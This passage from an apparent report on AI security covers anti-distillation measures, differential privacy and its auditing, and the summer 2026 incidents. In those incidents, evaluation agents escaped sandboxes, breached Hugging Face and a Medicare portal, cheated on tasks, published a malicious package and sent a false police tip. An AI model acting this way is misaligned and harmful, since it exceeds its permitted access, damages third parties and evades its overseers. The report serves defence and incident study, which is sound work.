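| No cap | 86,400 | 17 minutes |
| Cap, one account | 50 | 20 days |
| Cap, 100 accounts | 5,000 | about 5 hours |
| Cap, 100 accounts, provider links 90 of them | 550 | about 2 days |
| Cap, 100 accounts, provider links all of them | 50 | 20 days |

In the last two rows, the provider makes the accounts it has linked share a single allowance. If it fails to link even ten of 100 accounts, the attacker needs two days instead of 20. Checking identities and detecting linked accounts therefore matter as much as the cap.

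The table assumes that permits arrive evenly through the day. If every new account starts with a full bucket of 50, an attacker with 20 new accounts can make all 1,000 tries within minutes. New accounts should probably start with a small bucket that grows as they build a record of normal use. The advisory by the NSA, CISA and the FBI also recommends watching for new accounts that go straight to maximum usage.

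An ordinary cap can do little against a large network, as the Alibaba figures show. The 28.8 million exchanges, spread over 25,000 accounts and 45 days, come to about 26 per account per day. Some accounts must have sent far more than others, but a cap of 50 a day would not have stopped the average account, and a cap low enough to stop it would also have stopped many office workers. The later campaign was more conspicuous. At its peak, according to The Jerusalem Post, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million requests in a day, or roughly 850 each. A cap would have forced that campaign to find many more accounts.

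### Linking accounts and checking identities

To link accounts, a provider looks for things that unrelated customers rarely share, such as a payment card, a network address, or nearly identical prompts sent at the same moments. None of these signals is strong evidence alone. Students at one university share network addresses, and customers of a legitimate reseller may all appear to pay from one account. A provider can therefore give each signal a weight and treat accounts as a group when the total passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more copiers but also groups together more honest customers who have no connection to each other.

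Copiers respond by making their accounts look different. Moonshot used several types of account, which Anthropic says made the campaign harder to recognise as a single operation. The agencies' advisory describes software that automatically switches to another route when a provider blocks one. It also describes teams of developers sharing premium subscriptions bought in bulk, and recommends comparing each account's usage with what its subscription would normally support.

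A copier can also get around rate limits by spreading requests over several companies. Claude, for example, is available through Anthropic and through other companies' cloud platforms, and each sees only part of a copier's traffic. If four platforms each allow 50 requests a day, a customer registered with all of them gets 200. The platforms can enforce a common cap only if they share information about their customers, which raises the same privacy problem that Carlini and colleagues identified. Nevertheless, in *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), leaders in industry, government and civil society ranked sharing information about threats and incidents second in importance among possible improvements in AI security.

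Identity checks make false accounts more expensive. At $1 each, 25,000 false accounts cost $25,000, which is trivial for a large company. If a check on documents and payment details raises the price to $50, they cost $1.25 million. Quick bans also raise the attacker's costs, because an attacker whose accounts last two hours instead of 30 days needs 360 times as many to keep the same number running. Stolen API keys weaken both defences, because the account belongs to a real customer who has already passed the checks. A usage cap still limits how much the thief can take and how large a bill the victim receives.

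Identity checks also depend on what the provider is trying to prevent. Anthropic bars Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries from buying access to Claude. OpenAI and Google have confirmed that they legally serve the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, 蕃新聞 reports. Verifying such a customer's identity doesn't establish what it will do with the model's answers.

### Hiding the reasoning

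A provider can also make each answer less useful for training. The reasoning that a model writes before its final answer is often the most valuable part for a copier. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 on a Chinese financial news site, describes a test in which Anthropic trained models on the output of Claude Opus 4.8. A model trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8 per cent. The summaries reduced the benefit, but the copy still programmed well. Judging how much of the gain they removed would also require the copy's score before any of this training.

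Anthropic introduced further restrictions in autumn 2026. An API customer normally resends the whole conversation with each request and can edit earlier parts of it. People trying to copy a model made such edits to extract its hidden reasoning. API accounts created after 31 August cannot make these edits with Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. A two-stage classifier blocks other attempts to extract reasoning, such as asking Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language. Accounts that keep trying get lower usage limits. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for requests that its more accurate safeguards block.

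Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that these measures cut the amount of data copiers collected by about 90 to 99 per cent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that Anthropic measured this by the number of reasoning tokens extracted. Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack.

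This is the best published evidence that API restrictions can work against copiers, but Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects. If some copiers have found a route that its tools miss, their traffic will have disappeared from the total, and the defence will look more effective than it is. Others may have switched to another company's model, which helps Anthropic but does little to slow them down. Anthropic reportedly recognises this second problem and has urged other developers to adopt similar defences.

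### Costs to honest users

Every restriction also affects people who aren't copying anything. Researchers had used logit bias to control a model's output and to imitate further training without changing the weights, so removing it would have deprived them of a useful tool. Anthropic's ban on editing conversations requires some developers to rewrite working software. Its classifier wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1 per cent of requests, but that could mean nearly 1,000 wrongly blocked requests in every million, which customers now pay for. Anthropic says it has also given up revenue by turning away trillions of tokens' worth of paying traffic from copiers, so a developer that cares only about revenue has a reason not to restrict copying.

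Rate limits can also obstruct security testing. A tester limited to 50 attempts a day would take 600 days to record the 30,000 failures needed to rule out a success rate of one in 10,000. Outside testers therefore need accounts with a higher cap, and they should report that cap with their results.

Secretly altering answers is riskier than refusing to give them, because a researcher who triggers the change by mistake may publish a false result about what the model can do. An advisory from NSA, CISA and FBI recommends that developers subtly alter responses to suspected copiers to make the stolen data less useful. It also says that large copiers already check the quality of answers for signs of countermeasures, so they are better able than such a researcher to notice the change. In June 2026 Anthropic announced a related measure for Claude Fable 5, aimed at people using it to develop competing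 models, which makes the model less effective at this work without telling the user. Anthropic expected the measure to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Willison (2026) believed this was the first time the company had announced such silent interventions.

### Watermarks as a deterrent

Software commonly watermarks a model's answers by slightly favouring certain words, selected with a secret key, each time the model chooses a word. Readers would not notice, but in a long text the favoured words appear more often than chance would explain. A model trained on enough of this text may pick up the same preference.

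Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) found in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that this trace can survive training. With access to the suspect model's weights, they could detect the copying with high confidence even if only 5 per cent of the model's training text was watermarked. Many Chinese developers publish their weights, which would make the test easier to run.

The trace is much less likely to last if the copier tries to remove it. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025), Pan, Liu and colleagues removed inherited watermarks either by paraphrasing the text before training on it or by adjusting the finished model's word choices to cancel the preference. The second method kept most of what the copy had learned. A watermark is useful against a careless copier, but the companies in the advisory have the skills to remove one.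 They also drew on several developers' models at once, which dilutes any single watermark.

Some owners use a fingerprint to identify copies of their model, such as a secret question that only their model would answer in a particular odd way. This works best when someone has stolen the weights, because the stolen model still gives the odd answer. Someone who distils the model, training a copy on its outputs, will probably never ask the secret question, so the copy won't learn the answer.

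### How to evaluate a rate limit

A vendor can evaluate a rate limit by measuring the attacker's cost with and without it. The testers need a specific goal, such as collecting 100,000 usable answers, and the same budget in both tests. They should also have permission to do what real copiers do, including opening accounts under false names and buying access from resellers. A test limited to one account would produce the reassuring 20 days in the table above rather than the five hours an attacker with more accounts would need.

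The vendor of the email assistant might find that testers posing as a competitor can collect the 100,000 answers in one day for $500 without a cap, but need 30 days, $9,000 and 400 accounts with the cap and linked-account detection. The vendor should then train a small model on each set of answers, because hiding the reasoning in the API may make a copy worse even if the copier collects the same number of answers. It should also report how many honest customers reached the cap during the test.

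A cost of $9,000 would deter a student, but not a competitor who expects to save $1 million in development costs. The 30 days may be a bigger obstacle for that competitor than the money, provided that someone at the vendor is watching for new groups of accounts.

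## Differential privacy and the audit of a privacy guarantee

A customer whose mail helped train the email assistant may worry more about the model repeating that mail to a stranger than about a competitor copying the model. Rate limits slow down someone trying to extract such text, but they don't change what the model has learned. Differential privacy is applied during training and limits how much the finished model can depend on any one record in its training data. This limit has a mathematical proof, which few AI defences have, and an auditor can test whether the software stays within the limit.

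### Memorisation and membership inference

A language model learns to predict the next token of its training text. It can predict most of that text from general patterns of language, but a phone number follows no such pattern, so the model can predict one reliably only by memorising it. If the vendor trained the model on customers' emails, a stranger who types the first line of someone's signature may get the rest, including the phone number. Researchers call this training data extraction.

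In membership inference, a more modest attack, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether the developer trained the model on it. A model usually predicts text from its training data better than new text, so the attacker measures the model's error on the record, called the loss, and guesses "member" if the loss is below a chosen threshold. The true positive rate is the share of members that the attacker flags, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that the attacker flags.

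Membership in the training data can be sensitive in itself. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with one disease, anyone who can show that a neighbour's record was in the data has learned the diagnosis. Researchers also use resistance to membership inference as a minimum standard. Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) point out in *Debugging Differential Privacy* that an attacker who cannot tell whether a record was in the data cannot extract it, so a defence against membership inference also prevents stronger attacks.

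Removing names from data is a much weaker protection than differential privacy. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft written for NIST, recalls that in 1997 Latanya Sweeney identified the governor of Massachusetts in a medical database that contained no names. Sweeney matched gender, postcode and date of birth with the public voter register, and found that these three details single out 87 per cent of Americans. Ordinary email contains many more such details.

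### The definition

Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues defined differential privacy in 2006. Suppose a developer trains a model twice, once with Anna's data and once without. Training involves randomness, so each run could produce many different models. Differential privacy requires every possible result to be about as likely in one run as in the other. An attacker who studies the finished model then learns little that depends on Anna's data, whatever else they know.

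In symbols, a training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person's data, and any set of results S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

S could be the set of models that complete "Anna's number is" correctly. If a model trained without Anna's data has a one-in-a-million chance of doing this, then at ε = 2 a model trained with it has a chance of at most 7.4 in a million, plus δ. A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee.

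δ allows for rare failures. A method that picked one person out of *n* at random and published their whole record could still satisfy the definition, as long as δ was above 1/*n*. Developers therefore try to keep δ very small compared with 1/*n*.

To see how much protection a given ε provides, suppose the developer tosses a coin to decide whether to include one record in the training data, and an attacker guesses the outcome of the toss from the trained model. The table leaves out δ and shows the most that any attacker could achieve.

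| ε | e^ε | Coin tosses guessed correctly | Members found at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 7.4% |
| 4 | 55 | 98% | 55% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 99.97% |
| 19.61 | about 330 million | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Near and Darais report a consensus that an ε of 1 or less protects people well in most cases. Many organisations have used values up to 20, but experiments show that the higher values do not always give meaningful privacy. The last row gives the figure for the 2020 US census, and *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (2026) is about what that figure means.

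Such a large ε doesn't prove that the census gave no protection, because ε also depends on the δ that the organisation chose to report. Near and Darais give an example in which the same method has an ε of 1.45 if δ is 10⁻² and 4.39 if δ is 10⁻²⁰. Two values of ε are comparable only if δ is the same, and even then the limit on most attackers can be much tighter than a single pair of numbers shows.

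### DP-SGD

Developers usually train neural networks with differential privacy by a method called DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. It changes two things about ordinary training. Each round has five steps:

1. Choose a random batch of examples. Every example in the dataset has the same small chance, *q*, of joining.
2. Calculate a gradient for each example separately. This is a list of numbers, one per weight, that gives the change that would make the model predict this example better.
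3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length, *c*. With *c* = 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, shrinks to (0.6, 0.8). The gradient (0.3, 0.4) is already short enough and stays as it is.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise to every number in the total. The noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ × *c*.
5. Adjust the weights according to the noisy total.

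Clipping stops any one example from changing the total by more than *c*, and the noise makes it hard to tell whether that example contributed. The amount of noise doesn't depend on the batch size, so it obscures less of the useful signal in a large batch than in a small one.

Each round reveals a little about the data, so the developer has to account for the total. The simplest way is to add up the values of ε. For example, ten analyses with an ε of 0.1 each have a total ε of at most 1. Over 100,000 rounds of training, this sum would greatly overstate the privacy loss, so developers use software called a privacy accountant to calculate a tighter total. They can also set a given ε in advance and have the software choose the amount of noise needed to reach it by the end of training, as in the experiments in *LLM-CEG* (2026).

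### VaultGemma

The largest test of this method on a language model is VaultGemma, a model with one billion weights that Google released in September 2025. Google trained it on the same 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific articles as its earlier Gemma 2 27B. *VaultGemma* (Google's VaultGemma Team, 2025) reports an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Training took 100,000 rounds on 2,048 of Google's AI chips, with an average batch of about 518,000 examples.

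Many companies apply differential privacy only when they fine-tune, or further train, a finished model on their own data. The VaultGemma team argues that this can create a false sense of security, since the model may already have memorised personal details from its original training. VaultGemma's guarantee covers the original training as well.

The published settings allow a rough calculation of what the guarantee means for one example. The 13 trillion tokens fill about 12.7 billion examples of 1,024 tokens, so each has a chance of about 1 in 24,500 of joining a given batch and joins about four in total. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, give a formula for the total privacy loss after ℓ rounds, on a different scale from ε:

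R = ℓ × ln(1 + *q*² × (e^(1/σ²) − 1))

VaultGemma's σ was 0.614, which makes R about 0.0022. When R is small, an attacker guessing a coin toss is right at most about ½ + ¼√R of the time, which is 51 per cent here, compared with the limit of 88 per cent at ε = 2 in the table above. The formula assumes slightly simpler sampling than Google used, but that difference is far too small to explain the gap. For almost any realistic attacker, VaultGemma protects a single example much better than one would expect from its ε.

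The same arithmetic shows that δ is slightly larger than one divided by the number of examples, although the usual rule is to make it far smaller. This is probably harmless. Near and Darais explain that the choice of δ matters less for methods that add this bell-shaped noise, because these methods never publish a record outright, even in rare cases.

A more serious limitation is the unit of privacy, the piece of data that the guarantee protects. For VaultGemma, this is one sequence of 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. Google packed documents into these sequences, so a short email might share one with other texts, while a long report would take up several. The data could also include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate unit. The simplest rule for repeated data multiplies ε by the number of copies and also increases δ. For a text that fills one sequence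 and appears seven times, ε rises to 14. This rule is pessimistic, but it shows how quickly the formal protection weakens.

The VaultGemma team also tested memorisation directly. They took about a million samples of training text, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each, and checked whether it continued with the next 50. A continuation counted as approximately memorised if it differed from the original by up to 10 per cent. The team detected memorisation in every ordinary Gemma model but none in VaultGemma. Under the zero-success bound, the true rate could still be as high as three in a million, or about 38,000 sequences if the sample was representative. The proof is therefore better evidence for any single sequence. The test is useful because it checks the finished model, whereas the proof assumes Google's software had no bugs.

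VaultGemma's privacy cost it a lot of ability, as these scores show. The dash marks a test for which the team gave no score.

| Model | School science (ARC-E) | Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | Social situations (SIQA) | General knowledge (TriviaQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 1 billion weights | 51.8% | 39.1% | 46.2% | 11.2% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | 71.3% | 61.0% | 49.3% | 39.8% |
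| GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights | 51.1% | 47.9% | – | 6.0% |

The team concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. Some of the gap with Gemma 3 may come from Google's newer training recipe. The biggest loss is in general knowledge, which fits how DP-SGD works, because the method limits what a model can learn from a small number of documents, whether they contain a general fact or somebody's phone number.

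Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that a private model makes up false facts rather than leaving out the ones it failed to learn. VaultGemma's generated articles contained more errors than those of ordinary Gemma models. The researchers also fine-tuned an older model, GPT-J, on Wikipedia articles, including some about AI products that did not exist when its original training ended. After fine-tuning without differential privacy, the real articles supported 37.7 per cent of the claims GPT-J wrote about those topics. With differential privacy, the share was 33.8 per cent at ε = 16 and 31.6 per cent at ε = 8. The share before fine-tuning was 32.9 per cent, so at ε = 8 the model had apparently learned nothing useful about the articles. The differences are modest, and the one at ε = 16 could be due to chance.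 But a vendor that trains an assistant on its customers' contracts should expect it to get more of the details wrong if the training is private.

No larger language model with this kind of guarantee for all its training appears to have been released since VaultGemma, which Ramesh and colleagues still used as their example in September 2026. The leading commercial models are far bigger, and Near and Darais say that current methods work best for simple models and very large datasets.

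### Testing a claimed guarantee

The definition of differential privacy limits every possible attack, so one attack that does better than the limit disproves the claim. For membership inference, the limit is

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

Suppose the email assistant's vendor claims an ε of 2 and a tiny δ. If the claim is true, an attack with a false positive rate of 1 per cent can identify at most about 7.4 per cent of the members. An auditor who identifies 30 per cent at that rate has shown that ε is at least ln(0.30/0.01), or about 3.4, so the vendor's claim is false.

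The auditor estimates both rates from a limited number of trials, so the estimates can be very misleading. If an attack happens to flag one member and no non-members, dividing the two rates gives an infinite ε, although two more trials could completely change the result. Auditors therefore calculate a confidence interval for each rate, then use the lowest plausible true positive rate and the highest plausible false positive rate. In the table, the auditor always observes a true positive rate of 30 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent, and the last column shows what they can claim with 95 per cent confidence.

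| Members and non-members tested | True positive rate, at least | False positive rate, at most | ε, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of each | 21.2% | 5.4% | 1.4 |
| 1,000 of each | 27.2% | 1.8% | 2.7 |
| 10,000 of each | 29.1% | 1.2% | 3.2 |

With 100 of each, the auditor cannot reject the vendor's claim, even though the observed rates seem to contradict it.

An audit can refute a privacy guarantee but cannot confirm it, because an attack may fail either because the guarantee is sound or because the auditor chose a weak attack or the wrong records. The proof gives an upper bound on ε, and the audit gives a lower bound. The true value lies between them if the proof and the software are both correct.

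### The audit that found a bug

Tramèr and colleagues used this method to expose an error. Another group had published Backpropagation Clipping, a variant of DP-SGD, along with its code in 2022, and reported that a model trained with it recognised handwritten digits with 98.9 per cent accuracy at ε = 0.21 and δ = 10⁻⁵. This beat the best earlier results by a factor of 30.

The auditors took the standard set of 60,000 digits and added one more, with the wrong label and a checkerboard pattern in one corner. They trained 100,000 models with the extra digit and 100,000 without it. They measured each model's loss on that digit and guessed "member" whenever the loss was below 2.64. They had chosen the digit and the threshold using models from earlier runs, which they discarded so that the choice could not bias the result.

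The auditors guessed "member" for 4,922 of the models trained with the digit and for 174 of the others. If ε had been 0.21, the first count should have been no more than about 216. Allowing for chance in both counts, the auditors showed that ε was above 2.79, more than ten times the claimed value, with a probability of being wrong of less than one in ten billion. They could have disproved the claim with 99 per cent confidence using only 1,000 models, which would have taken about eight hours on one graphics processor.

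The error arose because the program averaged the loss over a batch of 4,096 examples, which made each example's gradient 4,096 times smaller before clipping. The clipping limit stayed the same, so an unusual example could still reach it. But the code set the noise as if the limit had also shrunk by a factor of 4,096, and therefore added 4,096 times too little noise. With the correct amount of noise, the models became much less accurate.

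The developers accepted the finding and began fixing the code. They were experienced, and two of them, Joseph Near and David Darais, later wrote NIST's guidelines on differential privacy. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two very similar mistakes in other software. They recommend a simple check that would have caught this one. If no example can contribute more than *s*, the total for a batch of *B* examples can't exceed *B* × *s*, but in the faulty code it did.

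### Auditing with one training run

Training 1,000 digit classifiers takes little compute, but training a large language model 1,000 times to audit it is impractical. Steinke and colleagues found a way to audit a model with a single training run by testing many records at once.

The auditor prepares a set of test records, called canaries, and tosses a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data. The developer then trains the model once, as usual. The auditor scores every canary, for example using its loss, then guesses that the highest-scoring canaries were in the data and the lowest-scoring ones were not. The auditor can decline to guess about the rest.

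If the training has an ε of 2 and a negligible δ, each guess has at most an e²/(e² + 1), or 88 per cent, chance of being right. Steinke and colleagues proved that the total number of correct guesses can be treated almost as if every canary had its own training run. If the auditor of the email assistant makes 100 guesses, the chance of getting at least 96 right at ε = 2 is below 1 per cent. An auditor who gets 96 right can therefore reject the vendor's claim and say with 95 per cent confidence that ε is at least 2.3.

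The number of guesses also limits how high a lower bound on ε the audit can establish. Even 100 correct guesses out of 100 would show only that ε is at least 3.5. An auditor who wants to test a claim of ε = 8 needs many more guesses.

Steinke and colleagues tried the method on an image classifier with a proven ε of at most 4. They could see the model's weights throughout training, and their audit showed that ε was at least 1.8. The canaries lowered the model's accuracy by less than 5 per cent. The result is consistent with the proof, but the audit would probably have missed a bug that raised the true ε from 4 to 5.

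An auditor who sees only the finished model does considerably worse. *UniAud* (2025) reports that single-run black-box audits can understate the real risk. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) notes that, for some algorithms, the lower bound from a one-run audit seems to stay below the true ε however many canaries the auditor uses. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) treats the audit as a message sent over a noisy channel to work out when a single run can be enough. Its method also detected real privacy violations in faulty software.

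Other researchers have tried to get more information from each run. In one procedure, the canaries are grouped into sets, the developer trains on one canary from each set, and the auditor has to identify it. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) compares this procedure with the original. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) focuses on designing better canaries. It also describes a tighter calculation, in which the auditor first estimates the strength of a guarantee based on Gaussian noise and then converts it to ε.

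All these audits need the developer's cooperation, because someone has to choose at random which canaries to include before training starts. Google published VaultGemma's weights, so anyone can look for memorised text in it, but an outsider can't insert canaries now that the model is trained. A buyer who wants this kind of evidence has to ask for it before the vendor trains the model.

### How far to trust a failed attack

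Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026), in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, argue that auditors should validate privacy tests as laboratories validate medical tests, on cases where they already know the answer. For example, a test with a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent will flag about one of 1,000 training records even if the model leaks nothing, so a few genuine leaks would be hard to distinguish from false positives. The test's report should state this detection limit.

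In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, published draft guidelines under which a dataset or model counts as anonymous only if the risk of identification is insignificant for every individual in it. But membership tests get their statistical power from averaging over many records and reveal little about any one of them. Brännvall and colleagues note that the Board asks organisations to document their tests but doesn't say how to design or validate them. A proof of differential privacy fits the legal standard better because it covers every record equally, although a regulator would still have to decide which ε is small enough.

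### What NIST advises buyers to check

In March 2025, NIST published the final version of its guidelines, Special Publication 800-226 (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), under the same title as the draft. According to NIST, the changes made the language more precise. The draft arranges the parts of a guarantee in a pyramid, with ε at the top and the unit of privacy just below it. The lower layers are the correctness of the algorithm, then the security of the system and access to it, and finally how the organisation collects data. Each part depends on those beneath it, so a small ε gives little protection if the software is wrong or the data is exposed.

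A buyer should ask which ε applies to all uses of the data together. If the email vendor retrains its spam filter every month on the same customers' mail, with an ε of 1 each time, it might advertise an ε of 1 even though the simplest rule, adding the values, gives a total of 12 after a year.

The unit of privacy often matters more to people than ε does. Event-level privacy covers one event, such as a single email or taxi trip. It hides whether someone took a taxi last Tuesday, but not where they live if they go home by taxi every night. User-level privacy, which Near and Darais recommend as the default, covers everything from one user. The email vendor could provide it by using at most 100 messages from each customer and adding enough noise to hide all 100, but this would make the model less accurate.

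Even "user" can be a misleading unit. Someone with two accounts counts as two users, as *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) points out, while a couple who share an account count as one. In interviews for *We Need a Standard* (2025), eight experts stressed that a published guarantee should name its unit, and one noted that companies may say "user" when they mean "device". Choosing a unit is even harder for text. If Bob writes to a colleague about Anna's illness, a guarantee for Bob's account treats the message as Bob's data, although Anna's privacy is at stake.

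Near and Darais advise organisations to use established software libraries instead of writing their own, and their experience with Backpropagation Clipping supports this. Libraries can contain bugs too, and *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) offers a "privacy debugger" for them. It uses grey-box access because programs with many connected parts are hard to check from inputs and outputs alone.

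Correct code can still leak information through side channels, such as how long a calculation takes. In *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks*, Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues (2026) found several side channels in their own data-processing platform. An insider could have used them to get around the platform's privacy guarantees, and an audit of the finished model would not have found them.

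### What the guarantee does not cover

Differential privacy hides what depends on one person's data, so it gives weaker protection to information that appears in many people's data. If five employees mention a planned merger in their mail, a user-level ε of 2 becomes 10 for that fact under the simplest rule, which multiplies ε by the number of people. If 500 mention it, the model can learn it as easily as it learns the name of a capital city. Ramesh and colleagues found that a private model needs repetition to learn a fact at all. Differential privacy therefore cannot keep a topic secret if the vendor wants the model to learn it from mail across the company.

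The guarantee also allows conclusions about a person that could be drawn without that person's data. If the model learns from other customers' mail that builders in one town usually pay 60 days late, it can predict that another builder there will pay late, even if that builder's mail was not in its training data.

The guarantee does not cover text that the assistant reads while it works. A differentially private model can still forward ten invoices to a stranger, because they are in the inbox it is reading and not in its training data. Protecting such text requires separate methods. *Differential Privacy in Generative AI Agents* (2026) describes one, DP-Fusion, which calculates the model's next-word probabilities with and without the sensitive words and blends the two to limit how much those words can influence the answer. Private training also does not stop anyone from copying the model.

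DP-SGD adds noise to the gradients but leaves the original data unchanged and just as sensitive, so a thief who breaks into the vendor's archive gets every email in full. Near and Darais write that such a breach completely nullifies the guarantee for that dataset. The vendor can reduce the danger by deleting the emails after training, but checking that it did so requires an audit of the organisation, because no test of the model can confirm the deletion.

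## The evaluation incidents of summer 2026: detection, containment and recovery

Filters, rate limits and differential privacy aim to prevent damage. When prevention fails, evaluating resilience means working out how quickly people noticed, stopped the damage and told those affected. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had to work this out for their own AI agents, which had entered other organisations' systems during internal runs. The agents did this without any prompt injection. In most cases, the company had asked them to hack a practice target and they went beyond it.

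### The breach of Hugging Face

Before releasing a model, OpenAI measures its hacking ability with a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It switches off some of its usual safeguards so that they don't hide what the model can do, and runs the agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep them off the internet. According to a technical report by OpenAI, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model escaped in July through a flaw in an internal service that supplied them with software packages. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, because they inferred that it might hold the answers to their tasks.

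OpenAI had several warnings. On 26 May, agents reached the internet through the package service, and around the same time an internal team saw forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop the test. A week later the agents' heavy traffic brought the package service down. Responders took the service offline on 5 July and rebuilt it after discovering that agents had gained administrator rights over it. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again just after midnight (UTC) on 8 July.

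The agents first obtained data from inside Hugging Face early on Saturday 11 July and ran their first command on its servers that afternoon. In under 13 hours they went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

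Hugging Face announced the breach three days later in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI's alarm went off at 12:03 on 19 July, when agents were attacking its own research systems. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials as ones it had already replaced. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

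METR, an independent evaluator, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then examined the agents' behaviour. Three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reproduces the start of their report. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, writes in a summary that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes took part in the unsanctioned communication, and that the agents had found a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task within four hours. The investigation focused mostly on 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as relevant, so the dates of the earlier warnings and of OpenAI's response come mainly from OpenAI's account, although the company also hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings.

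### The Australian Medicare portal

OpenAI took much longer to discover another breach. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, an internal agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government body, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and texts tabled in parliament, reports that the agent broke in and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs.

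At 2.42am on 10 September, OpenAI emailed an inbox that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Nobody read the email until staff made their daily check the next afternoon, almost 36 hours later. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then revealed the breach and said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

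### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search began on 23 July and that the company stopped all cyber evaluations the same day, after finding suspicious transcripts. By the next day it had identified three incidents among 141,006 test runs. An outside company, Irregular, had provided the test environment. Anthropic had told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

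In one incident, Claude attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. In another, it published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. PyPI's security tools removed the package after about an hour. In the third, a research model scanned some 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Two of the three affected organisations replied when Anthropic contacted them on 27 July, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

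In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which was in transcripts that its first search had missed. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and the review turned up nothing else as severe.

Agents had also misused ordinary websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes models submitting sensitive forms and working around restrictions on data, sometimes on US government sites. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and it submitted a made-up sighting through a police form about an unsolved murder. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Philadelphia police said the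 tip was dated 18 July and that they had flagged it as spam and never investigated it. Stan's *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (2026) notes that agents also filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the State Department processed.

In the table, "not given" marks a date missing from these accounts.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Irregular's test environment | False police tip |
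|---|---|---|---|---|
| Began | 8 July (internet access), 11 July (entry) | 19 June | January, for the earliest of four incidents | 18 July |
| Noticed | By 13 July at Hugging Face, 19 July at OpenAI | By 12 August | 24 July for three incidents, August or later for the fourth | Not given |
| Noticed by | Both companies' monitoring | OpenAI, reviewing old runs | Anthropic, reviewing old runs | Anthropic |
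| Contained | 13 July by Hugging Face, from 19 July by OpenAI | Not given; repairs under way on 14 September | 23 July, when Anthropic stopped its cyber tests | Not given |
| Affected party told | 20 July | 10 September | 27 July, for the first three incidents | After about two months |
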